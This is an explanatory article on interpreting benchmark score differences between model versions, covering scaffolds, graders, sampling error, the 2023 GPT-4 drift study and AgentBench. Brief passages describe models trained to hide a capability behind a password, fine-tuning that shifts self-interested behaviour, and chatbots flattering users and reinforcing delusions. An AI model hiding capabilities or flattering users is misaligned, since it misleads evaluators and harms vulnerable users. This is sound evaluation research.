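# Comparing successive language models on agent and planning benchmarks, and when a difference in score is a difference in capability

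## What a benchmark score says about a model

A language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. Developers release models in fixed versions, also called snapshots. For example, gpt-4-0613 is the June 2023 snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4, and the name "GPT-4" covers several snapshots. When a new version comes out, its developer and outside testers publish its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Readers tend to take a higher score than the last version's as a sign that the new model is more capable.

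Benchmark scores need the most careful interpretation when a task has many steps. In a planning task, the model receives a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For example, it may have to work out which blocks to move, and in what order, to turn one stack into another. Some benchmarks require the whole plan in a single reply, while others let the model act, read the result and act again. In the second case, the score measures an agent, which is the model together with the software that runs it. That software is called the scaffold, or often the "harness".

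### The loop inside an agent

When an agent has to rebook a passenger's flight, its scaffold assembles a prompt from the request, some standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (a flight search, a booking command) and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with text. The scaffold finds an action in that text, such as a flight search with two dates, runs it, and adds the result to the record. Then it builds the next prompt. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or the attempt reaches a limit on steps, time or money. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on clinical tasks, calls the scaffold a harness and defines it as three procedures, one that builds the context, one that executes the action and updates the state, and one that decides when to stop. The model's role is to choose an action given the context, between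 the first procedure and the second.

This division of labour gives the scaffold a good deal of influence. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the model can access the state of the task only through what the scaffold puts into the prompt, and that it carries no memory of its own from step to step. If the scaffold drops an early search result to save space, the model has to search again or do without it. If the model writes a sensible action in a layout that the scaffold cannot read, nothing happens, or the attempt counts as a failure. This format failure looks the same in the final score as a bad plan.

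Once the loop ends, a grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may end with a message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader can mark a good solution as a failure. Anthropic reports that on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, but the benchmark scored the attempt as failed.

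### Capability, behaviour and elicitation

A model's behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt in a particular setting, while its capability is what it can do under some reasonable prompt, scaffold and budget. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a 2023 commentary on changes between GPT-4 snapshots, explains that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is long and expensive. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, costs far less, and shapes which of those capabilities appear in the model's replies. On this account, two snapshots of one pre-trained model can behave very differently and still have much the same capabilities. The two stages are less cleanly divided in later models, since developers now also use extensive training after pre-training to improve reasoning, but behaviour and capability are still distinct.

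Elicitation means finding the prompt, scaffold and budget that bring out a model's capability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods: breaking a task into parts in the prompt, giving the model access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several replies, placing the model in a scaffold, or having several copies criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A low score from a poorly elicited model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

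Researchers can choose how strictly to define a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance stays above a baseline across many similar questions and prompts, and survives small rewordings. It then separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need more training. The looser definition, under which success in one reasonable setting is enough, is better for comparing versions because a new version often needs a different prompt from the old one. But nobody can try every setting. *The Elicitation Game* addresses this problem with models that researchers trained to hide a capability until the prompt contains a password. Because the researchers know the capability is there, they can check whether an elicitation technique finds it. They can't make this check on an ordinary model, so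 if a technique fails to find a capability, the model may still have it.

### A score has three inputs

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) writes a benchmark score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c the scaffold and j the grader. Here c also includes the settings (the prompt, the limits on length and the budget). A leaderboard fixes one scaffold c₀ and one grader j₀ and reports S(m, c₀, j₀) for a list of models. Readers treat these scores as facts about m. The paper proves that, in the extreme case where the scaffold makes every decision that matters and the grader checks only the form of the answer, one can infer nothing about the model from its scores.

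Ordinary cases are less drastic. Often a new version arrives with a new scaffold, and then the published gap is a sum of two parts:

S(new, c₂, j) − S(old, c₁, j) = [S(new, c₂, j) − S(old, c₂, j)] + [S(old, c₂, j) − S(old, c₁, j)]

When both the model and its scaffold (the software around it) change, the difference in score is the sum of two effects: changing the scaffold around the old model, and changing the model inside the new scaffold. Suppose the old model scored 50% in the old scaffold and the new model scores 62% in the new one. If the old model would score 58% in the new scaffold, then 8 of the 12 points came from the scaffold and 4 from the model. Separating the two effects requires running the old model again in the new scaffold, which testers often don't do.

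Holding c fixed removes the second bracket, but the comparison may still be unfair, because a scaffold that engineers tuned to the old version may handicap the new one. Letting each version run in its own best scaffold avoids this problem, but a sufficiently helpful scaffold can do the planning itself. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses results from 22 agent benchmarks to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a ranking would hold up if the test conditions changed. Rankings of fixed model–scaffold pairs, with only the tasks changing, scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models, which also have to hold up under other scaffolds, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. An agent leaderboard is therefore a good guide to the pairs it lists, but a fair to very poor guide to the models, depending on the benchmark.

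Several things tend to change along with the version, and any of them can move a score:

- The handling of prompts. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* confirmed that the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 gave a bare yes or no to arithmetic questions that asked it to think step by step.
- Output style. The same snapshot put formatting marks around its code that are not part of the program, which counts as an error if the grader tries to run the whole reply.
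- Limits on how much text the model can take in and how much it can produce, which decide whether a long history or a long plan fits.
- Reasoning effort. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write long intermediate reasoning before it answers, and reasoning effort is a setting that makes it write more or less. Hardy and colleagues treat one model at two effort settings as two models. Others count the setting as part of c.
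- Price. A fixed sum of money buys more steps or more attempts from a cheap version than from an expensive one.
- Run-to-run variation. Two versions with the same average can differ in how regularly they solve a given task, which is why some benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all of them do.
- Exposure to the benchmark. A later version has usually trained on later text, which may include the tasks and their solutions. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, consists of issues from public code repositories.

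Unlike the other factors listed, exposure to the benchmark's tasks during training changes the model itself, so changing the scaffold won't remove its effect. But a remembered answer isn't evidence that the model can plan.

### Sampling error

Chance can also produce a gap when nothing else has changed. The tasks in a benchmark are a sample from all the tasks that its builders might have chosen, and each attempt is a sample from the replies that the model might have given. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard statistics for this situation. If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, one attempt each, the standard error of its score is

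SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model succeeds on 60% of 50 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 7 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 46% to 74%. Two of the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed, SWE-bench Verified Mini and the airline part of τ-bench, have 50 tasks.

If the old version of an agent solves 30 of the 50 tasks and the new one solves 33, the new version leads by 6 percentage points. The standard error of that lead combines the standard errors of the two scores as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which comes to about 10 points, so the lead is about 0.6 standard errors. Two equally skilled agents would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, more than half the time.

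A comparison task by task does better. Tasks that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when the analyst subtracts the two results on each task before averaging. The variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), so the more the two models succeed on the same tasks, the smaller the error. In practice everything depends on the tasks where they disagree. The same 30 and 33 successes can arise in different ways:

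| Tasks only the new version solved | Tasks only the old version solved | Standard error of the 6-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10 | 9.7 points |
| 8 | 5 | 7.2 points |
| 3 | 0 | 3.4 points |

The top row is roughly what two models with unrelated successes would produce, and pairing doesn't reduce the error in that case. The middle row is closer to what happens in practice. Wang (2025) compared models in pairs on many benchmarks in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired error of a difference is about as large as the error of one model's score. In the example, this lowers the standard error from 10 points to 7, which is still larger than the 6-point lead.

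The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the two versions were equally capable, three disagreements would all favour the same version one time in four. The formulas above also assume that averages follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows in simulations that the resulting error bars are usually too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred tasks. The problem is worst for scores near 0% or 100%. An agent that solves 50 out of 50 tasks gets an error bar of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval, one of the paper's recommended methods, runs from about 93% to 100%.

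Repeated runs also help, because they average out the noise that comes from the model's own replies. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison detects the difference at the conventional 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with many runs per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. An analyst with five runs on each of 50 tasks has to average the runs within each task first, rather than treat them as 250 separate tasks. More runs cannot reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks.

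A real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% level. With 50 tasks, one attempt at each and Wang's rule of thumb, that is 19 points. Detecting the 6-point lead with the same probability would take about 520 tasks.

Many gaps between versions are much larger than this. Anthropic notes that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, that is more than ten standard errors, too large a rise for sampling error to explain. The scaffold could explain some of it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite independent monitoring in which scores on the same benchmark differed by up to 15 points when only the scaffold changed.

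A tester can check what causes a gap in score between two versions by accepting answers in another format, moving both versions to a second scaffold, giving both the same budget in money or tokens, and repeating the runs. If the gap closes under any of these changes, it came at least partly from the format, scaffold, budget or chance. If it remains under all four, a difference in capability is the most likely explanation. The main alternative is that the newer version had already seen the tasks in training.

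## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In the early summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), published that July, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The results seemed to prove the users right. Some scores fell sharply between the two dates, although others rose steeply. The models are now out of date, but the study is still useful because its later versions include tests that separate the effects of format and prompting from other causes.

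The researchers sent the same prompts to both snapshots through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other programs query a model. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 0.1, close to its minimum. The final version of the study has eight tasks, including arithmetic, programming, a medical exam and an opinion survey. For the survey, the researchers also ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice. The March snapshot's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions and the June snapshot's on 7.0%, while the two snapshots' answers differed from each other on 27%. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls comparing a model with itself a null test, and names the 2.8% and 7.0% figures as the closest published precedent.

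### Correct programs that would not run

For the programming test, Chen and colleagues took the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises with an automatic judge. They chose new problems so that the models were less likely to have seen the solutions in training. The prompt asked for only the code. They submitted each reply to the judge unedited and counted it as a success if it was valid Python and passed the tests. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, and GPT-3.5's fell from 22% to 2%.

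The June snapshots had a habit of putting their programs inside a code fence, a pair of markers made of three backquote characters each, with the word "python" after the first. In a chat window, the fence makes the program appear in a neat box. To a Python interpreter it is a syntax error. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code and submitted the programs again, the results looked very different:

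| Snapshot | Reply as returned | Non-code text removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

If correct programs are counted regardless of the text around the code, GPT-4's score rises by 18 points between March and June instead of falling by 42. GPT-4 wrote 26 correct programs in March, and the judge accepted all of them. In June it wrote 35, but the judge rejected 30 because of the surrounding text. GPT-3.5 wrote 23 correct programs in March and 24 in June, and the judge rejected 12 of the March programs and 23 of the June programs for the same reason.

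The test had only 50 problems, so the 18-point rise is less certain than the reversal makes it look. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points and the rise is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Comparing the snapshots problem by problem would probably lower the standard error to about 7 points and put the rise above that threshold. Either way, the corrected scores are hard to reconcile with any sizeable loss of programming ability.

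The July version of the study reported scores only for replies as the models returned them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this penalized the newer model for its extra formatting and did not test whether the code was correct. Chen and colleagues later added corrected scores, which confirm the objection.

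### An agent that could not read its own model

In the agent test, by contrast, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, while GPT-3.5's fell by almost 9 points. Chen and colleagues ran both models in a ready-made ReAct agent from LangChain, a software framework for building applications on top of language models. In a ReAct agent, the model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as looking up a Wikipedia article. The agent answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one passage, and an answer counted only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

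The scaffold's prompt told the model to write each step in a fixed layout, with an action name in square brackets followed by text. When a reply didn't follow this layout, the scaffold produced the error message "could not parse LLM Output". One question in the study was whether two people were Democrats or Republicans. March GPT-4 correctly worked out that both were Democrats but didn't use the layout, so the agent returned the error message instead of the answer.

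Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with one example and don't measure how often it happened, so their study doesn't establish how much of the 36.6-point rise came from GPT-4 writing replies that the scaffold could read. Some indirect evidence suggests that the share was large. GPT-3.5 lost almost 9 points, so it must have scored at least about that much in March, far above GPT-4's 1.2% in the same scaffold. Yet March GPT-4 did better than March GPT-3.5 on arithmetic and somewhat better on programming, so its low score here was probably due to trouble with the scaffold rather than with the questions.

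The grader may also have contributed. Exact matching marks a correct answer wrong if it contains extra words. Between March and June, GPT-4's replies became shorter and its score rose, while GPT-3.5's replies became 30% longer and its score fell. To separate these causes, a tester would have to count the parsing errors, rerun the March snapshot with a more tolerant parser, and accept correct answers that are worded differently. AgentBench, a benchmark from the same summer, records format failures separately.

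### Prime numbers

The most widely reported result was about prime numbers. In the July version, Chen and colleagues asked the models about 500 numbers, with prompts such as "Is 17077 a prime number?" and an instruction to think step by step before answering yes or no. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The average length of GPT-4's replies fell from 821 characters to 4, the length of "[No]".

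All 500 numbers were prime. A program that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100%, and one that answered "no" to everything would have scored 0%, without either of them examining a single number. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out, and a later version of the study added 500 composite numbers (numbers with a divisor other than 1 and themselves), drawn at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. With the larger set, GPT-4 fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Blind guessing would score 50%. The researchers also repeated the test without the request to think step by step:

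| Snapshot | Without step-by-step request | With step-by-step request | Effect of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | +24.4 points |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% | +0.1 points |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% | −0.9 points |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% | +15.8 points |

The request made no difference to June GPT-4, which went straight to an answer and nearly always answered that the number was composite. Of all the questions, 49.9% were composites that it labelled correctly, 48.8% were primes that it labelled as composite, and only 1.2% were primes that it recognised. It therefore recognised 2.4% of the primes, the same figure as in the July version of the study. Its score rose from 2.4% to 51.1% only because half of the questions now had "no" as the right answer.

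March GPT-3.5 did write out its reasoning, but only after answering "No", so the reasoning could not improve the answer. For 17077, it answered "No", then reasoned to the correct conclusion that the number is prime, and got no credit. The June snapshot reasoned before answering.

### Capability or default answer?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence of a change in capability. They tested the models on their own set of 500 composites, each the product of two primes above 30, so that a model couldn't identify them by their last digit. March GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and June GPT-4 called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were guessing and that only the default guess had changed. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can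 Get Worse over Time*, Kapoor suggested that the later fine-tuning data might have contained fewer primes and more composites, though nobody outside OpenAI could verify this.

They also read March GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and found that the model often listed the necessary divisions without doing them. For 19997, the reply rules out 2, lists every other prime up to 139, and then concludes that none of them divides the number. The conclusion is correct, but the reply contains no division by any of the listed primes.

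If March GPT-4 was only guessing, its 84.0% on the larger set needs an explanation. About 67% of composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, so the last digit was enough to identify most of those Chen and colleagues tested. Narayanan and Kapoor tested only composites with no factor below 30, which are the hardest to identify and make up about 5% of the composites in that range.

A simple rule's score can depend heavily on which composites are tested. Suppose a program answers "composite" if a number is even or ends in 5, and "prime" otherwise. It gets every prime right and about 67% of the randomly drawn composites, for a total of about 84%, the same as GPT-4's score in March. If tested on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, the program would get none of them right.

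The replies that Chen and colleagues examined by hand are consistent with March GPT-4 having worked this way, though the match doesn't prove that it did. They drew eight numbers at random, judged the logic of the replies mostly sound, and found the conclusion correct in seven. Five of the eight numbers were prime. Of the three composites, 16450 is even and 9175 ends in 5, and the model got both right. The third was 4323, the only composite that required a real search for divisors, and the model called it prime. In its reply, the model gave 4323/3 as "1441 with a remainder", although the division is exact, and made the same mistake with 11, which goes into 4323 exactly 393 times.

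Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict that all four snapshots were "equally awful" is therefore fair for composites without small factors but too harsh for numbers in general. March GPT-4 caught the easy cases when it wrote out its steps, while June GPT-4 answered immediately and so didn't catch them this way. Even without the step-by-step request, March GPT-4 led by 8.6 points, more than chance would explain with 1,000 questions. Its immediate answers depended at least slightly on the number being tested, while June GPT-4's hardly did.

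Chen and colleagues later added a better test of multi-step calculation, which asked models to count "happy" numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Each of 500 questions asked how many happy numbers there are in a range containing 6 to 10 numbers. A model can't answer correctly with a default "yes" or "no", and has to carry out a long series of small sums to find the right count, which is at most 4 in these ranges.

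When asked to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. Without that request, it scored 27.0% and 32.0%. Its average reply to the step-by-step prompt shrank from 2,164 characters to 10. March GPT-4 could clearly do this calculation when it wrote out the steps, since its score was too high to come from lucky guesses. June GPT-4 replied with only a number, usually 1, and scored about as well as it did without the request.

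The June scores don't show whether GPT-4 could still do the calculation. The obvious test is to search for another prompt that makes the June version write out the steps, and then compare its accuracy with the March version's. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Narayanan and Kapoor report such a result. The case for an unchanged capability rests instead on the general argument that fine-tuning leaves a model's capabilities largely as they were.

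### Following instructions

Chen and colleagues proposed that many of these changes occurred because GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. To test this separately from mathematics and programming, they gave it simple instructions about the form of its replies. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. When they asked it not to apologise or describe itself as an AI model, compliance fell from 74% to 19%.

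The first of these figures mostly reflects a formatting failure. The June version of GPT-4 put its answer in square brackets but capitalized the first letter, which the researchers counted as a violation. A checker that ignored capitalization would presumably have found little change.

Some of the decline is harder to attribute to grading. June GPT-4 followed single formatting instructions about as well as March GPT-4 (changes of −2 to +4 points), but it was worse at following two at once. Its accuracy fell by 24 points when it was told to remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word. In one example with two instructions, it put a comma after every character instead of every word, which any reasonable grader would mark wrong.

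### Why a lost behaviour matters to users

Chen and colleagues didn't claim that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse, and Zaharia confirmed this to Narayanan and Kapoor. Zou told Scientific American that it is very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. The researchers were concerned because people build software around a model's behaviour. A program that sent GPT-4's code straight to an interpreter would have worked about half the time in March and one time in ten in June. The June snapshot wrote better code, but its users wouldn't have benefited until somebody found the cause of the failures and removed the code fences.

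Removing a code fence takes a few lines of programming, but finding out that the fence is the problem can take much longer, especially when the model is one component of a large system. Kathleen McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that people learn how to prompt a model to get what they want, and have to learn again when the model changes. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, writing that it is little comfort to a user whose product has stopped working that the capability still exists and only needs a new prompt. They noted that OpenAI's dated snapshots eased the problem, but that each was available for only a few months.

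The score for code as returned, on which June GPT-4 did much worse, is the relevant one for someone with a finished product they can't easily change. Someone who wants to know what the model can do, or is about to build something new with it, will learn more from the score with the code fences removed, on which June GPT-4 probably did better.

### Silent changes since 2023

The March and June snapshots had different names, so a developer could choose between them. A change in behaviour is harder to notice when the model's name stays the same. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's performance over the same year and found both gains and losses. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, its score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. On a test of recognising emotions in text, it rose from 25% in June to 29% in July, then returned to 25% in September. Chen and colleagues reported that most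 shifts on common benchmarks were below 5%.

Running whole benchmarks every day is expensive, so later researchers looked for cheaper ways to detect changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, which some providers report. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each one model as offered by one provider) and checked whether the average log probabilities for the first token of the reply had shifted. In tests on models they had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

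They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same, and none on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details. The method doesn't show whether a change came from a new model or from new hardware or software, and probabilities can shift without changing any benchmark score. The 37 changes are therefore evidence that endpoints aren't stable, but they don't show whether the models behind them got better or worse.

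A follow-up by the same group, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), works without access to the probabilities. The method uses prompts for which a model gives two possible first tokens almost equal probability, because even a tiny change to the model then shifts its output towards one of them. Over 23 days, the group found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. In one case, the provider's public changelog showed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Anyone who compared scores under the old name from before and after that date would have been comparing two models without knowing it.

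The largest documented reversal was in conduct rather than problem-solving. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They ran 14 simulated conversations of 20 turns each in October 2025 and compared them with conversations that an earlier project had recorded in August using the same starting prompts. Both sets used the API endpoint that OpenAI provides for testing the GPT-5 model in ChatGPT. In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as disagreeing with the user. In October, helpful behaviours were more common by a similar factor. The equivalent endpoint for GPT-4o, an older model, gave roughly the same results both times, so a difference in procedure is less likely to have caused the reversal.

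A product can also get worse while the model stays the same. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times.
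- On March 26, it introduced a bug that could delete the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, so that the agent became forgetful and repeated itself.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep replies short, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

Anthropic had reversed all three changes by April 20. Developers who used the same models directly through the API were unaffected. The complaints were hard to diagnose because the changes affected different groups of users at different times, and Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of testing. Its effect appeared only when engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect.

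Kaplan's experiments suggest that the choice of settings can also hide a change in the model. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested it for self-interested behaviour and similar traits. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers barely changed until 90% of the training examples were harmful, but with reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share increased. Kaplan tested the model's tendencies rather than its skill at a task, but the measured difference between versions also depended on the settings in the prime-number test, where GPT-4's snapshots were 33 points apart with the step-by-step request and 9 points apart without it.

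*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies treat a model update like any other change to software they depend on and run automatic compatibility tests before adopting it. Such a test, applied to code as returned, would have blocked June GPT-4 in 2023. Blocking it would have been right for a product that couldn't handle code fences, even though June GPT-4 solved 35 of the 50 problems and March GPT-4 solved 26.

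## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AgentBench

Chen and colleagues didn't count the parsing failures in their LangChain test, but *AGENTBENCH* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) counted such failures that same summer. It ran 27 language models through eight simulated environments and recorded each run's score and how the run ended. The models included gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 and gpt-4-0613, the June snapshots that often added code fences. GPT-4 scored 4.01 overall and GPT-3.5 scored 2.32.

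The eight environments are:

- Operating system: the model types commands into a Linux terminal, for example to count the files in a folder.
- Database: it writes SQL, the standard database language, to look up or change records.
- Knowledge graph: it answers questions by exploring Freebase, a collection of linked facts, in at most 15 actions.
- Card game: it commands a team of four fish in a turn-based battle against a simple program.
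- Lateral thinking puzzles: it reconstructs the story behind a strange event by asking yes-or-no questions, which another copy of GPT-3.5 answers.
- Household: it carries out chores in a simulated home described in text.
- Web shopping: it searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a description.
- Web browsing: it picks the next click or entry on a saved web page.

AgentBench tested every model under nearly the same conditions. The prompt required a thought followed by an action in each turn and usually included one worked example. The temperature was 0, and each model got a single attempt at each task. When the conversation grew beyond 3,500 tokens, the scaffold kept the instructions, dropped the oldest turns that followed them, and added a note with the number of missing messages.

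### Where the gap comes from

The raw scores differ greatly between environments. The average model scored 30.7 in web shopping and 3.5 on the puzzles, so a plain average would mostly reflect the easier environments. Liu and colleagues therefore divided a model's score in each environment by the average score of all 27 models there, and then took the mean of the eight results:

overall score = (1/8) × Σ (model's score in environment i ÷ average score in environment i)

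This formula reproduces both published totals and divides the gap of 1.69 among the environments:

| Environment | Test tasks | Average of 27 models | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Share of the 1.69 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 50 | 13.0 | 78.0 | 16.0 | 0.60 |
| Card game | 20 | 12.0 | 74.5 | 33.7 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge graph | 150 | 13.9 | 58.8 | 25.9 | 0.30 |
| Puzzles | 50 | 3.5 | 16.6 | 10.5 | 0.22 |
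| Operating system | 144 | 10.8 | 42.4 | 32.6 | 0.11 |
| Web browsing | 177 | 11.6 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 0.10 |
| Web shopping | 200 | 30.7 | 61.1 | 64.1 | −0.01 |
| Database | 300 | 13.0 | 32.0 | 36.7 | −0.05 |

The household and card game environments account for about 60% of the gap between the two models' overall scores, although they contain only 70 of the 1,091 test tasks. One card game can move the overall score as much as 16 database tasks. GPT-4 completed 39 of the 50 household chores and GPT-3.5 completed 8, a difference far too large to be chance. GPT-4's lead in the card game is less certain because it is based on few games, but it is still nearly three standard errors.

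GPT-3.5's two leads are much weaker evidence. Its 4.7-point lead on databases is about 1.2 standard errors, and its 3-point lead in web shopping is less than one. GPT-3.5 may also have had a small advantage on databases because Liu and colleagues used it to generate some of the table rows and SQL statements and to reword the instructions.

### How the runs ended

Liu and colleagues sorted every run into one of five categories by how it ended. "Completed" means the run ended normally, whether or not the result was right. "Context limit exceeded" means the conversation grew too long for the model's context window, which happened only with two older OpenAI models. "Invalid format" means the reply didn't follow the required layout. "Invalid action" means the layout was right but the environment didn't allow the action. "Task limit exceeded" means the model used up its turns or kept repeating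 itself.

The averages over all 27 models vary widely. The table leaves out context limits, which ended at most 3.5% of runs in any environment.

| Environment | Completed | Invalid format | Invalid action | Task limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 13.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 22.1% |
| Card game | 51.2% | 38.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Puzzles | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% |
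| Operating system | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.9% |
| Web browsing | 56.6% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Web shopping | 54.9% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Database | 37.9% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

Some of these differences come from the rules of the environments. The database scaffold allowed no retries, and its prompt said that a reply matching none of the permitted patterns would fail immediately. The card game gave the model five tries to produce a legal move before it lost. More than a third of card games still ended in a format failure, so retries alone were not enough for the weaker models.

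In the environments that contribute most to the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, many runs ended in invalid formats or actions, on average across the 27 models. But 19 of those models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, which scored far lower than the commercial ones and dominate the averages. GPT-4 succeeded at 78% of the household tasks, so invalid actions ended at most 22% of its runs there, compared with an average of 64.1% across all models.

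On average, the eight commercial models completed 61.5% of their runs and the open models completed 39.1%. Invalid formats ended 6.0% of the commercial models' runs and 10.4% of the open models' runs. Invalid actions ended 4.6% and 13.6%, respectively. The four OpenAI models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, completed between 53.8% and 71.9% of their runs.

### The most that format failures could hide

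Invalid formats can't explain the whole gap between GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's overall scores. They occurred in only three environments (databases, the card game and web shopping). Even if a more tolerant scaffold had given GPT-3.5 a perfect 100 in all three and GPT-4 had gained nothing, GPT-3.5's overall score would have risen from 2.32 to 3.77, which is still below GPT-4's 4.01.

The real effect was probably much smaller. A rate of 6.0% across eight environments is equivalent to 48% of the runs in a single environment. If GPT-3.5 was a typical commercial model, and all its format failures happened in the card game, where a point counts most, turning them all into wins would add 0.5 to its score, or about 30% of the gap. But the 6.0% may be somewhat low, because the breakdown by type of model implies that about 9% of all runs ended in an invalid format, and the breakdown by environment implies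 almost 14%.

A run can also fail when the scaffold can parse the model's output. On databases, the average model completed 37.9% of its runs and succeeded on 13.0% of the tasks, so about a third of the completed runs were correct. If the runs lost to format failures had succeeded at the same rate, a tolerant parser would have turned about a third of them into successes.

Invalid actions in the household are harder to rule out. Together with format failures, they could cover the whole gap if they accounted for all of the 84% of household runs that GPT-3.5 failed, but the averages make this unlikely. An average rate of 4.6% across eight environments is equivalent to 37% of the runs in one. If GPT-3.5's rate was typical too, and all 37% fell in the household and would otherwise have succeeded, its household score would rise from 16% to 53%, still 25 points below GPT-4's.

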